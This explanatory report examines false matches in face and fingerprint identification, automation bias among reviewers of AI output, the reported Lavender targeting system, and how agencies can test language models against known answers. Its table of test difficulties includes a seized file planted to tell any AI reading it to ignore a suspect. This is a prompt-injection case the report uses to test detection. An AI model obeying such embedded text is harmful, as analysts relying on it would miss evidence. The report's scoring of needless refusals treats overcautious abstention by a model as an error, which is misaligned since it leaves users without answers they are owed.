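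People on different sides of the argument can take very different error rates from trials like these. Of the people officers stopped, 64% had been wrongly matched, and 19% of all alerts led to a confirmed match. Researchers who evaluated a trial in South Wales counted an alert as false if officers rejected it, a method that gives 38% here. Others divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned, often thousands an hour, which gives a tiny percentage. Fussey and Murray did not choose between these methods. The share of alerts that are false is the useful figure for someone deciding whether to stop a person, while the rate per face matters more to a commuter who walks past the cameras every day.

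Most of the alerts that remained after human review were wrong, and officers had compared the photos before all 14 mistaken stops. The watchlists also had errors. Some people were matched correctly but were listed for a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with.

The software has improved greatly since then. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in a year and had ten false alerts. The force's own *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false. A later Metropolitan Police statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, gives 12 false alerts for "last year", again from more than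 three million faces.

British Transport Police had a similar false alert rate per face but no correct matches. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against the technology, reports that the force's pilot scanned over 330,000 faces and produced a single alert, which was false.

Sussex Police scanned 180,000 faces and reported 61 alerts, none of them false, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. At London's rate, Sussex would have expected fewer than one false alert, so the result doesn't show that its system is better than London's.

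| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London trials, 2018–19 | Not in the audit | At least 14 | Unknown | Between 33% and 81% |
| London, 2024–25 | Over 3 million | 10 | 0.0003% | About 1% or less |
| London stations, 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |
| Sussex | 180,000 | None reported | 0% | 0% |

The range for the early trials depends on the 20 alerts that nobody checked against the person's identity.

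Eight of the ten people in London's false alerts were Black. The Metropolitan Police said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. The sample is small, but the claim about significance is hard to accept. If ethnicity made no difference, roughly half the people scanned would have to be Black for there to be at least a 5% chance of eight or more Black people among the ten. About 13.5% of Londoners were Black in the 2021 census, although the force doesn't spread its cameras evenly across the city. A watchlist with many Black people on it could also produce part of the imbalance.

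Independent tests suggest that false matches depend heavily on the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, had 400 volunteers walk past police cameras among crowds of more than 130,000 people. Briefly's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition* summarises the results. The system showed bias at a threshold of 0.56. At 0.6 it produced only seven false positives, but all seven people were from ethnic minorities. The laboratory estimated that at 0.6 about 1 passer-by in 60,000 would wrongly match a watchlist of 1,000 people, and 1 in 6,000 would wrongly match a watchlist of 10,000. These estimates grew with the size of the watchlist much as the formula predicts.

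### How a lead became an arrest

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. A Michigan State Police examiner later took a still from the shop's security video and used it to search a database of police and driving licence photos. The results included an old licence photo of Robert Williams, who had not been in the shop. The examiner's report to the Detroit police carried a warning in capital letters that it was "an investigative lead only" and not probable cause for arrest.

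Detectives put the licence photo in a line-up with five others and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the video. She picked Williams, and the police used her choice to get an arrest warrant. In January 2020 they arrested him in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. When Williams held the still next to his face, the detectives could see that he was a different man. Prosecutors dropped the case.

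The contractor was treated as a witness who had confirmed the lead, but she had compared Williams's photo with the same video the software used. The software had chosen him because his photo resembled that video, so she was likely to pick him whether or not he was the thief. A receipt, a phone location or a witness who had met the thief would have been independent evidence.

Police made the same kind of mistake again after his case became famous. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, no relation, on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman. The New York Times reported that software had returned six possible matches for a man in a blurred video, and that the victim then picked Williams from a line-up. Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location put him about 12 miles away. He spent more than two days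 in jail.

The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a facial recognition match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. At least eight wrongful arrests were known by then. American police publish no national count of facial recognition searches or resulting arrests, so an error rate can't be calculated from these numbers.

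American immigration agents search a much larger gallery. Their phone app, Mobile Fortify, compares a person's face with about 200 million government images, according to the news site 404 Media. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, told the site in 2025 that officials considered a match a "definitive" determination of someone's status. He said agents could then disregard evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate. In January 2026 the site reported testimony that the app had returned two different names for one detained woman in Oregon, both wrong. One case isn't enough to estimate how often the app fails, but agents who disregard a birth certificate could miss evidence that a match is false.

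### How well people check candidates

Grother treats the software and the person reviewing its results as one system, whose false alarm rate depends on both. Experiments suggest the person is often the weaker part.

David White and colleagues (2015) showed people lists of eight passport photos that software had selected from a large database. Participants had to pick out the person shown in another photo or decide that none of the eight matched. They made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used such software every day did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points, which suggests that training can help even though years of ordinary practice may not.

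In 2018 Jonathon Phillips and colleagues gave people 20 difficult pairs of photos and asked how likely each pair was to show the same person. They scored the answers by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.93 for forensic face examiners and 0.68 for students. The best algorithm, from 2017, scored 0.96. Combining one examiner's judgement with that algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' judgements, presumably because people and software make different mistakes.

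Human review can still be useful despite these results. Grother thinks people may still do better than software at ruling someone out, for instance by noticing a small feature that appears in only one of the two photos. Reviewers may also be better at telling twins apart if the photos are good. This suggests asking reviewers to look for a reason why the candidate is the wrong person, rather than to choose the best face in a list. That task may become harder as software improves, because a better algorithm that can't find the right person will return closer lookalikes.

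### Four experts and the wrong fingerprint

The most detailed account of a database search returning a lookalike concerns a fingerprint. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a print on a bag of detonators and sent a digital image of it to other countries. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes what the FBI did with it.

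An FBI computer searched millions of prints and listed 20 candidates without their names. An examiner compared the prints side by side and decided that one candidate, Brandon Mayfield, had left the print. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief agreed. Mayfield was a lawyer in Oregon whose prints were on file from a 1985 arrest.

The FBI put him under 24-hour surveillance. Agents learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but they found nothing that tied him to Madrid. On 13 April the FBI learned that Spanish examiners had compared the prints with a negative result. Two days later, before finding out why, its laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident" in the match. It sent an examiner to Madrid to explain the match.

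Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness. A court appointed an independent expert, who also identified the print as Mayfield's on 19 May. That same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield the next day, and he later received an apology.

Daoud's prints were not in the FBI database, so no candidate on the list could have been right. The computer searches for the most similar arrangement of ridge endings and splits, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that it had returned an unusually close wrong match. Up to ten of these features in the print from Madrid matched both Daoud's finger and the wrongly matched man's.

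After seeing that similarity, the examiners began to find further points in the blurred print that were not there, because they had seen them in Mayfield's clear one. They also explained away the differences, deciding that the whole upper left part of the print, which did not fit, came from another touch, perhaps by someone else. They believed they had at least 15 matching points, more than the 12 that some countries required. A stricter numerical rule might therefore have changed nothing, because their bias had added to the count.

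The second FBI examiner knew that a colleague had already declared a match, and some outside experts thought this had biased the verification. The inspector general found no compelling evidence that it had, partly because the court's expert, who did not work for the FBI, made the same mistake. All four experts had judged the same misleading pair of prints, which was the more basic problem.

Mayfield's religion could not have influenced the first identification, because the examiners knew only a file number. The inspector general thought his religion and legal work probably made the laboratory slower to reconsider. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have looked again if the man had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a character from washing machine adverts. The false match had led agents to investigate Mayfield's life, and what they found made the match seem more believable.

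### What helped, and where language models differ

Raising the match threshold reduces false matches, but agencies can lower it again. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests of the older software that British police use to search stored photos. At one setting, 0.04% of searches for white people produced a false positive, compared with 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The Guardian reported that police chiefs had raised the threshold to reduce this bias, which cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained of getting fewer leads.

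Published tests have been more dependable. NIST runs every company's algorithm on the same photos, which the companies cannot see beforehand, and reports false matches by age, sex and region of birth. A buyer can therefore reject an algorithm whose false match rate varies widely between groups before anyone uses it on the public.

Corroboration rules are the most direct protection against wrongful arrests like Robert Williams's in Detroit. To settle his lawsuit, the city's police agreed in 2024 not to arrest anyone on a facial recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. The line-up rule matters more, because detectives had already treated the line-up as the corroboration that the first rule requires.

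Agencies can't copy all of this for language models. A face matcher gives a score for whether two photos show the same person. A tester can run it on pairs with known answers, count the false matches and misses at each threshold, and choose the balance between them. A language model's answer about the crates in Trieste contains claims about a date, a payment, a cargo and an inspection, and each can be wrong for a different reason. No single setting reduces the risk of error in all of them by a known amount. An agency could ask the model for a confidence figure for each claim, but it would have to test those figures separately for each kind of claim.

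A face search returns a real photo even when the match is wrong, whereas a language model can invent a dinner that connects two men. The model's answer is easier to check in one respect, because it can cite records that an analyst can open, while a similarity score gives no reasons.

The procedures the inspector general recommended after the Mayfield case are easier to apply here than the thresholds. Examiners were to write down what they saw in the unknown print before looking at the candidate's, and the FBI was to adopt blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion. Similarly, an analyst could note the arrival date in the port log before reading what the model wrote about it. A colleague could then read the bank transfer and say who paid for what, without knowing that the model had named Melnik.

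## What human review catches and misses

A colleague who reads the bank transfer without knowing the model's answer is less exposed to automation bias, which takes two forms. A reviewer can make an *error of commission* by acting on a wrong output, such as accepting that Yuri Melnik paid for the crates, or an *error of omission* by missing something because the system did not flag it, such as the customs entry missing from the model's answer.

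The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both errors in 1999 among students who monitored the gauges of a simulated aircraft. Some students had an automated aid that usually announced important events. When the aid failed to announce one, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. The gauges showed every event to both groups.

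In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that both experts and novices accept wrong output (errors of commission) and overlook what the output leaves out (errors of omission). Teams make these errors too, and training and instructions do not prevent them. Most experiments with language models measure only errors of commission, because they show people an answer and record whether they accept it. Much less is known about how often reviewers make errors of omission.

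### Why reviewers stop looking

Parasuraman and Manzey explain these errors mainly by attention. People monitor an automated system less closely when other, manual tasks compete for their time. An analyst with nine open cases will work on those instead of checking an answer that looks complete. This is often sensible, since a tool that is nearly always right doesn't need an hour's checking each time, but it means the rare wrong answer gets little attention too.

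Rare errors are harder to see. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures that imitated baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. If reviewing text works the same way, a better model will make fewer errors, but reviewers will miss a larger share of them.

A system's good record can make people trust it too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures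 were 82.3% and 45.5%.

The effort required also affects how well people review AI answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when each correction took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an answer gets harder to check. An agency can make checking easier by having each cited passage open next to the claim, instead of in another database with its own login.

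The evidence that fluent wording misleads analysts is weaker. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI-written assessments too much weight because the writing sounds authoritative. That seems likely, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified tested the idea directly.

Adding reviewers can make each one feel less responsible. Senior officers approved the West Midlands report, and the Chinese ship report circulated through the military, before anyone caught the false claims. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60% of errors. Two such reviewers working independently would together miss 16%. If each relies on the other and catches only 40%, together they miss 36%, only slightly less than the 40% that one reviewer working alone misses.

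### Experiments on national security judgements

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer, then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

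People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern fits that explanation, but some participants who changed their answers were following good advice, so the figures measure deference rather than mistakes.

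In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants, who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see the right answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, but that description had little effect on civilians.

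This result gives more reason for hope about training than the 2010 review did, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. The cadets and civilians took part three years apart and differ in many other ways. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and civilians 52%, which is close to guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but people who are guessing have little reason to stick to a first answer.

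In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 30 participants 50 media articles to assess. One group's setup resembled an analyst's today, with a tool that searched the articles, summarised them and picked out names. Under time pressure, that group produced better assessments, and its probability estimates were closer to those of experts. The researchers also found that AI was of limited use with ambiguous and contradictory information, which is where analysts most need help. They compared whole assessments, so their main results don't show what share of the tool's mistakes people caught.

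Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than the public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that found strong bias used online workers with no stake in the answer. The radiologists are a reason not to rely too much on this finding, since they were doing something close to their daily work.

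### Doctors checking a language model's answers

The best recent evidence on professionals who check language models comes from medicine. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically.

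*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors offered sound suggestions scored 84.9% on average, while those offered suggestions with errors planted in half the cases scored 73.3%. The loss on the cases with errors was presumably about twice the difference between these averages. It was probably larger still among the doctors who looked at the suggestions, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% did.

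In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a system much closer to an archive search. It retrieved medical texts, answered questions about skin disease and cited its sources. Forty-six physicians first answered each question alone, then read the system's answer and citations and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

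That is a large net benefit, and an agency should not ignore it, but the average does not show how the physicians behaved when the system was wrong. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these cases and gave it up in 17.

### Whether citations, explanations and confidence figures help

In Chanda and colleagues' study, citations gave physicians useful information. The system was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a citation that supported the answer, and 65.8% when they didn't. But wrong answers were much harder to resist when a citation seemed to support them. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the system's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did.

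The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged which citations were supportive. Difficult questions may have both led to misleading sources and made the physicians uncertain. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, found that providing sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers.

The two findings are compatible because a source helps when a reader can see that it doesn't support the claim, but may do harm when it appears to support a false one, as the phone record did for the two Melniks.

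Explanations have a mixed record of helping reviewers catch errors. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study in which biased AI reduced the accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly protect them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance, but also work showing that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A quotation from the port log is easy to check in this sense, but judging a paragraph on why Melnik probably paid for the crates means redoing much of the investigation.

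Confidence figures may do harm if readers misunderstand them. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so they wouldn't need to.

In Warren and colleagues' experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and sources slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy a response seemed. The effect disappeared once participants learned whether the response was correct. The experiment measured people's impressions and did not test whether they found errors. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes another experiment, with 1,364 participants, in which seeing a model's answers and stated confidence appeared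 to make people more confident.

Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer looks more promising. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. An agency would have to measure both effects before adopting it.

### When the reviewer makes the answer worse

Reviewers can also trust a model too little. Ethan Goh and colleagues found in 2024 that physicians scored 76% on diagnostic cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites the result as evidence that a tool's value depends on both its quality and how doctors use it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which physicians did better with a model than without one but did not clearly beat the model alone.

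The same thing seems to have happened with the dermatology questions. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that their system alone was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for physicians who had its help. In 219 decisions, the physician's first answer or the system's was right, but not both. Physicians ended with the right answer in 141 of these, but would have been right in 171 if they had always followed the system.

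The same pattern appears outside medicine. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining the two tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI and to hurt when they were worse.

An analyst and a model working together can do worse than either would alone. Suppose each answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 64 questions, both wrong on four, and disagree on 32. If the analyst picks the right answer in only 40% of the disagreements, the pair gets about 77 questions right, compared with 80 for either alone. An analyst could choose that badly if the model's wrong answers had convincing citations.

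Trusting an automated system too little can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. *Trusting the Tool* notes that this kind of distrust often comes from false alarms.

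These experiments do not justify removing the reviewer. They used questions with known answers, and the model had a good record on those questions. Few agencies can have comparable evidence of a model's accuracy on their own archives. Average accuracy also treats all errors alike, although wrongly naming a man as a smuggler may do far more harm than leaving a question open.

### Lavender

The best-known account of hurried human review concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. The system, which was not a chatbot, used machine learning to score how likely residents were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, according to *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the reporter that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

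The officers said the army approved wide use of the lists after staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found about 90% correct. According to Abraham, officers often served only as a "rubber stamp". One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The true number is uncertain, because the accuracy of the sample check depended on the intelligence that staff used for it. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve the full list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

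What officers checked mattered as much as how long they took. Sources told Abraham that Lavender sometimes marked people who had the same name as a militant or were using a phone that a militant once owned. Confirming that such a person was a man would not reveal the error, even if an officer spent ten minutes on it.

The Israeli military denied this account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. In a statement to the Guardian, it described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could lawfully attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

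Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the claim that officers had only seconds was probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, and the military's rules don't show how long officers spent. More time might help if officers were rushed, but it would do little if commanders had already decided to accept one wrong name in ten.

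### How many errors get through

Suppose a model gives an agency 200 answers, 10 of them wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of the wrong answers remove six and leave four. If they also reject 5% of the 190 right answers, they lose nine or ten correct ones. About 2% of the remaining answers are wrong, down from 5%. The four wrong answers that got through have a reviewer's approval, so the next reader may check them less carefully.

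At ten minutes an answer, this review takes about 33 hours. The costs below are rough estimates on the same basis.

| Remedy | Evidence that it helps | Cost for 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the answer | Moderate; reduced over-reliance in experiments | Up to 33 more hours |
| Second reviewer who doesn't know the first verdict | Moderate; strongest where context can mislead | 33 more hours |
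| Required search for contrary records | Weak, but directed at errors of omission | About 7 hours, if software runs the searches |
| Planted errors | Good for measuring vigilance, weaker for improving it | About 3 hours for 20 errors, plus the time to write them |
| Limit of six answers an hour | Indirect, from research on workload | 23 more hours if reviewers now take three minutes each |

In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making 199 participants think before accepting an AI's advice, including asking them to decide first. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. Deciding first does not always prevent over-reliance. The cadets and the dermatology physicians had all committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and some still gave up a correct one.

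Analysts can read the records a model cites before they read its claims, as with the port log, even though they can't search a million records before asking the model. To save time, an agency could require this reading order only for claims that might lead to action against someone.

A 2006 experiment by Itiel Dror and colleagues illustrates why a second reviewer shouldn't know the first verdict. The researchers gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to be a match years earlier, and said they were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched to Brandon Mayfield. Three examiners now found no match, one could not decide, and one repeated the original verdict. The sample was small, but each examiner's new verdict was compared with their own earlier one.

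In the example with 200 answers, four errors got past the first reviewer. A second reviewer who independently catches 60% of them would leave one or two. But those four are probably the more convincing errors. If the second reviewer catches only one, three remain, and the agency has spent 33 hours removing one wrong answer. That may still be worthwhile if the answer would have put someone in prison.

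Of these remedies, only a search for contrary records looks directly for what the answer left out. The evidence on making analysts consider alternatives is discouraging, though. In 2019 Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel asked 50 intelligence analysts to solve a problem, some of them using a standard method for comparing hypotheses. The researchers found mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias, and signs that it might increase error. A search may work better because it can bring in new evidence, such as the customs entry, whereas those analysts only weighed evidence they already had.

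Airports already test screeners with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. An agency could similarly plant false statements in a model's answers and use the share that reviewers catch to estimate how many real errors they miss. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and find six real ones, there were probably about ten real errors (6/0.6), so about four got through. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the model's own.

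Estimating the share of errors that reviewers catch also requires enough planted errors. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Someone must remove every planted statement before the answers circulate, or the test will put false intelligence into the archive.

A limit on cases per hour gives reviewers time for the other checks, since nobody can open five records in 20 seconds. Reviewers may still use that time poorly, so the agency also has to specify what to check, such as a date of birth. If the agency can't spare 33 hours for 200 answers, it can review only those that might affect someone and mark the rest as unchecked.

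## Testing a system before analysts rely on it

Once a system is in use, planted errors show how many mistakes reviewers miss. Before then, an agency needs to measure how many mistakes the system makes, which requires ground truth.

Just Security points out that predictions about what a person will do have "no fully observed ground truth", so often nobody knows the right answer even afterwards. If a model identifies a building as a military facility during an exercise, a tester can check. But if it flags a man as a likely attacker and he never attacks anyone, the flag may have been a false positive, or something may have stopped him. If it doesn't flag a man who later attacks, it may have missed the signs, or there may have been none.

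This objection is sound for flags but a little too strict for misses. An attacker the system did not flag lowers its detection rate, whether or not anyone could have foreseen the attack. But attacks are so rare that an agency might wait decades before it had seen enough of them to estimate that rate.

An agency could also score predictions in groups, as weather forecasters do. Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 people a 10% chance of committing a burglary. If its estimates are accurate, about 100 of them will commit one. This method might work for common crimes, although police records show only who was caught. It can't work for terrorism, because the agency would have to leave all 1,000 people alone to see what they did.

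### Which questions an agency can score

| Question | Source of the right answer | Reasonable use of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Does any record report that Melnik met Keller in March? | The records | Answer with citations |
| Do these two records concern the same Yuri Melnik? | Passport numbers, fingerprints or a closed case | Suggest a match for a person to check |
| Did the two men meet in March? | Independent evidence such as surveillance, in some cases | Produce a lead |
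| Did Melnik smuggle weapons? | A sound conviction, in a few cases | Collect the records for and against |
| Will Melnik attack somebody? | None | List relevant records, without a verdict |

Analysts may phrase the last question differently, such as "Which of Keller's contacts should worry us most?" Ranking the contacts would mean predicting how dangerous each one is. The test should include requests like this, and the system should pass only if it returns the relevant records and declines to rank people.

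Agencies already act on such predictions from human analysts, whose error rate is also unmeasured. This could be used to defend a model's predictions, but it is also a reason for caution about human ones. A supervisor can ask an analyst to defend a judgement about one man, whereas a model can apply the same mistaken idea to everyone in a city in an afternoon. It seems better to leave predictions to a named person who has to answer for them.

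An agency has to get most of its evidence about a model by testing the model's answers. Just Security notes that companies may refuse to share a model's training data and internal workings, even with a government, and that nobody can yet reliably tell by inspecting those workings whether a model is reasoning correctly.

### Choosing the decision and the tolerable error

Testers should begin with the decision that the answers will inform, because the acceptable error rate depends on how the answers are used. Suppose a unit expects to ask 5,000 questions a year about links between people. If each false link wastes ten minutes of an analyst's time, an error rate of 2% wastes about 17 hours a year, which is a small loss for a useful tool. If a link can lead the police to search someone's home, the unit might accept no more than one wrongful search a year.

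The unit can use that limit to calculate how many false links the model may produce. If reviewers catch 60% of false links and every one they miss leads to a search, the limit allows at most 2.5 false links in 5,000 answers, or 1 in 2,000.

Before the test, officials should write down the highest rate of false links they will accept. Otherwise, if the agency has already paid for the system and it produces one false link in 200 answers, they will be tempted to decide that this rate is good enough.

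### Building an archive with known answers

Invented records give testers the most complete ground truth. Testers first write down who exists, who met whom and who owns what. They then produce intercepts, informants' reports, bank records and port logs from those facts, much as Roig did for the trap questions described earlier, so they know which records are relevant to each question and which questions have no answer.

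Invented records tend to be too tidy, though. A program that writes 10,000 intercepts will probably give the callers complete sentences and consistent names, while real callers mumble, joke and use nicknames. To test the system on realistic records, the agency can use a closed case in which independent evidence later settled the main facts, and restore the archive as it stood before anyone knew those facts.

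A test set of closed cases over-represents solved cases, and the official outcomes may be wrong. For two months in 2004, the FBI wrongly treated a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings as a confirmed match to Brandon Mayfield. An agency testing a system should report its scores on invented records and closed cases separately. If the scores differ a lot, the closed cases are probably the better guide to real use.

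The answer key can also contain errors. For *GeopoliticalQA*, Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026) had a model write 5,525 questions and answers about 415 public reports on subjects such as armed conflict and sanctions. A second model judged 8% of the answers unfaithful to the evidence. If that many answers in a key are wrong, it can't be used to show that a system errs less than 1% of the time.

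People disagree about the right answer too. When three analysts rated the same 100 items from that set, all three gave the same score only 63% of the time, averaged over six measures of quality. So for closed cases, two people should write each answer separately, and a third should settle any differences.

The archive should contain the kinds of difficulty that analysts meet in real records.

| Difficulty | Example | Right response |
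|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable question | Nothing in the archive shows where Keller lived in 2017 | No record gives his address |
| Near-identical names | Two Yuri Melniks stayed at the same hostel | Keep them apart, or say that the records don't settle it |
| Stale record | A 2019 address, with a newer one from 2023 | Give the newer address and its date |
| Contradictory records | Two port logs give different arrival dates | Report both |
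| Planted deception | A forged invoice, or a seized file that tells any AI reading it to ignore Keller | Report the warning signs, and still cover Keller |
| Another language | The only account of a meeting is in Russian | Find it and translate it correctly |

Testers should put the same facts into every language the agency works in, both as typed text and as recorded speech. If the system answers correctly from a typed Arabic message but not from a recorded call with the same content, the fault is probably in the transcription.

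A test overstates a system's error rate if it has a larger share of hard questions than analysts ask. Suppose a system gets 1% of ordinary questions wrong and 20% of those about near-identical names. If half the test questions are about such names, its error rate on the test is 10.5%. If only 5% of analysts' questions are about such names, its error rate in use will be about 2%. The agency should report the error rate for each type of question, and weight these rates by how often analysts ask each type to get an overall rate.

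### Scoring each kind of error

Each kind of error needs its own score, and each score needs the right denominator.

| Score | What testers count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | Claims that the cited record does not support | All claims in the answers |
| False links | Pairs of different people that the system joins | All pairs of different people tested |
| Missed records | Relevant records absent from the answer | All relevant records in the archive |
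| Invented answers | Answers to questions that have none | All unanswerable questions |
| Needless abstentions | Refusals despite sufficient evidence | All answerable questions |

The last score is needed because a system can avoid confabulating by refusing to answer. Solopova and colleagues gave six models the passages needed to answer each question, and two of the smaller ones still refused 14% and 18% of the questions, mostly without good reason.

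NIST runs the nearest public equivalent of such a test at its annual Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). One part of TREC uses a scoring method from *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024), which checks whether a report contains the facts a reader needs and whether its citations support them. The method also gives credit for correctly stating that the collection cannot answer a question, according to *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025).

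*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST's assessors applied this method. Research teams' systems wrote short English reports from about four million news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. The assessors worked in four steps.

1. They read articles that the systems had found or cited, and marked the useful passages.
2. They turned those passages into questions and answers that a good report should cover.
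3. They checked whether each cited article supported its sentence.
4. They recorded which of the questions each report answered.

An agency could copy most of this procedure. The first step is the weak point, because an article that no system found would usually not reach the assessors and so would not count as missed. An archive of invented records avoids this problem, because the testers already know which records are relevant.

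*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on a general collection of documents. In both tests, the systems that covered the most facts were poor at supporting their sentences, and those that supported their sentences best left out most of the facts.

| Test | System | Needed facts covered | Support from citations |
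|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrie and colleagues | Best coverage | 23% | 31% |
| Lawrie and colleagues | Best support | 18% | 64% |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | Best coverage | 39% | 36% |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | Best support | 6% | 84% |

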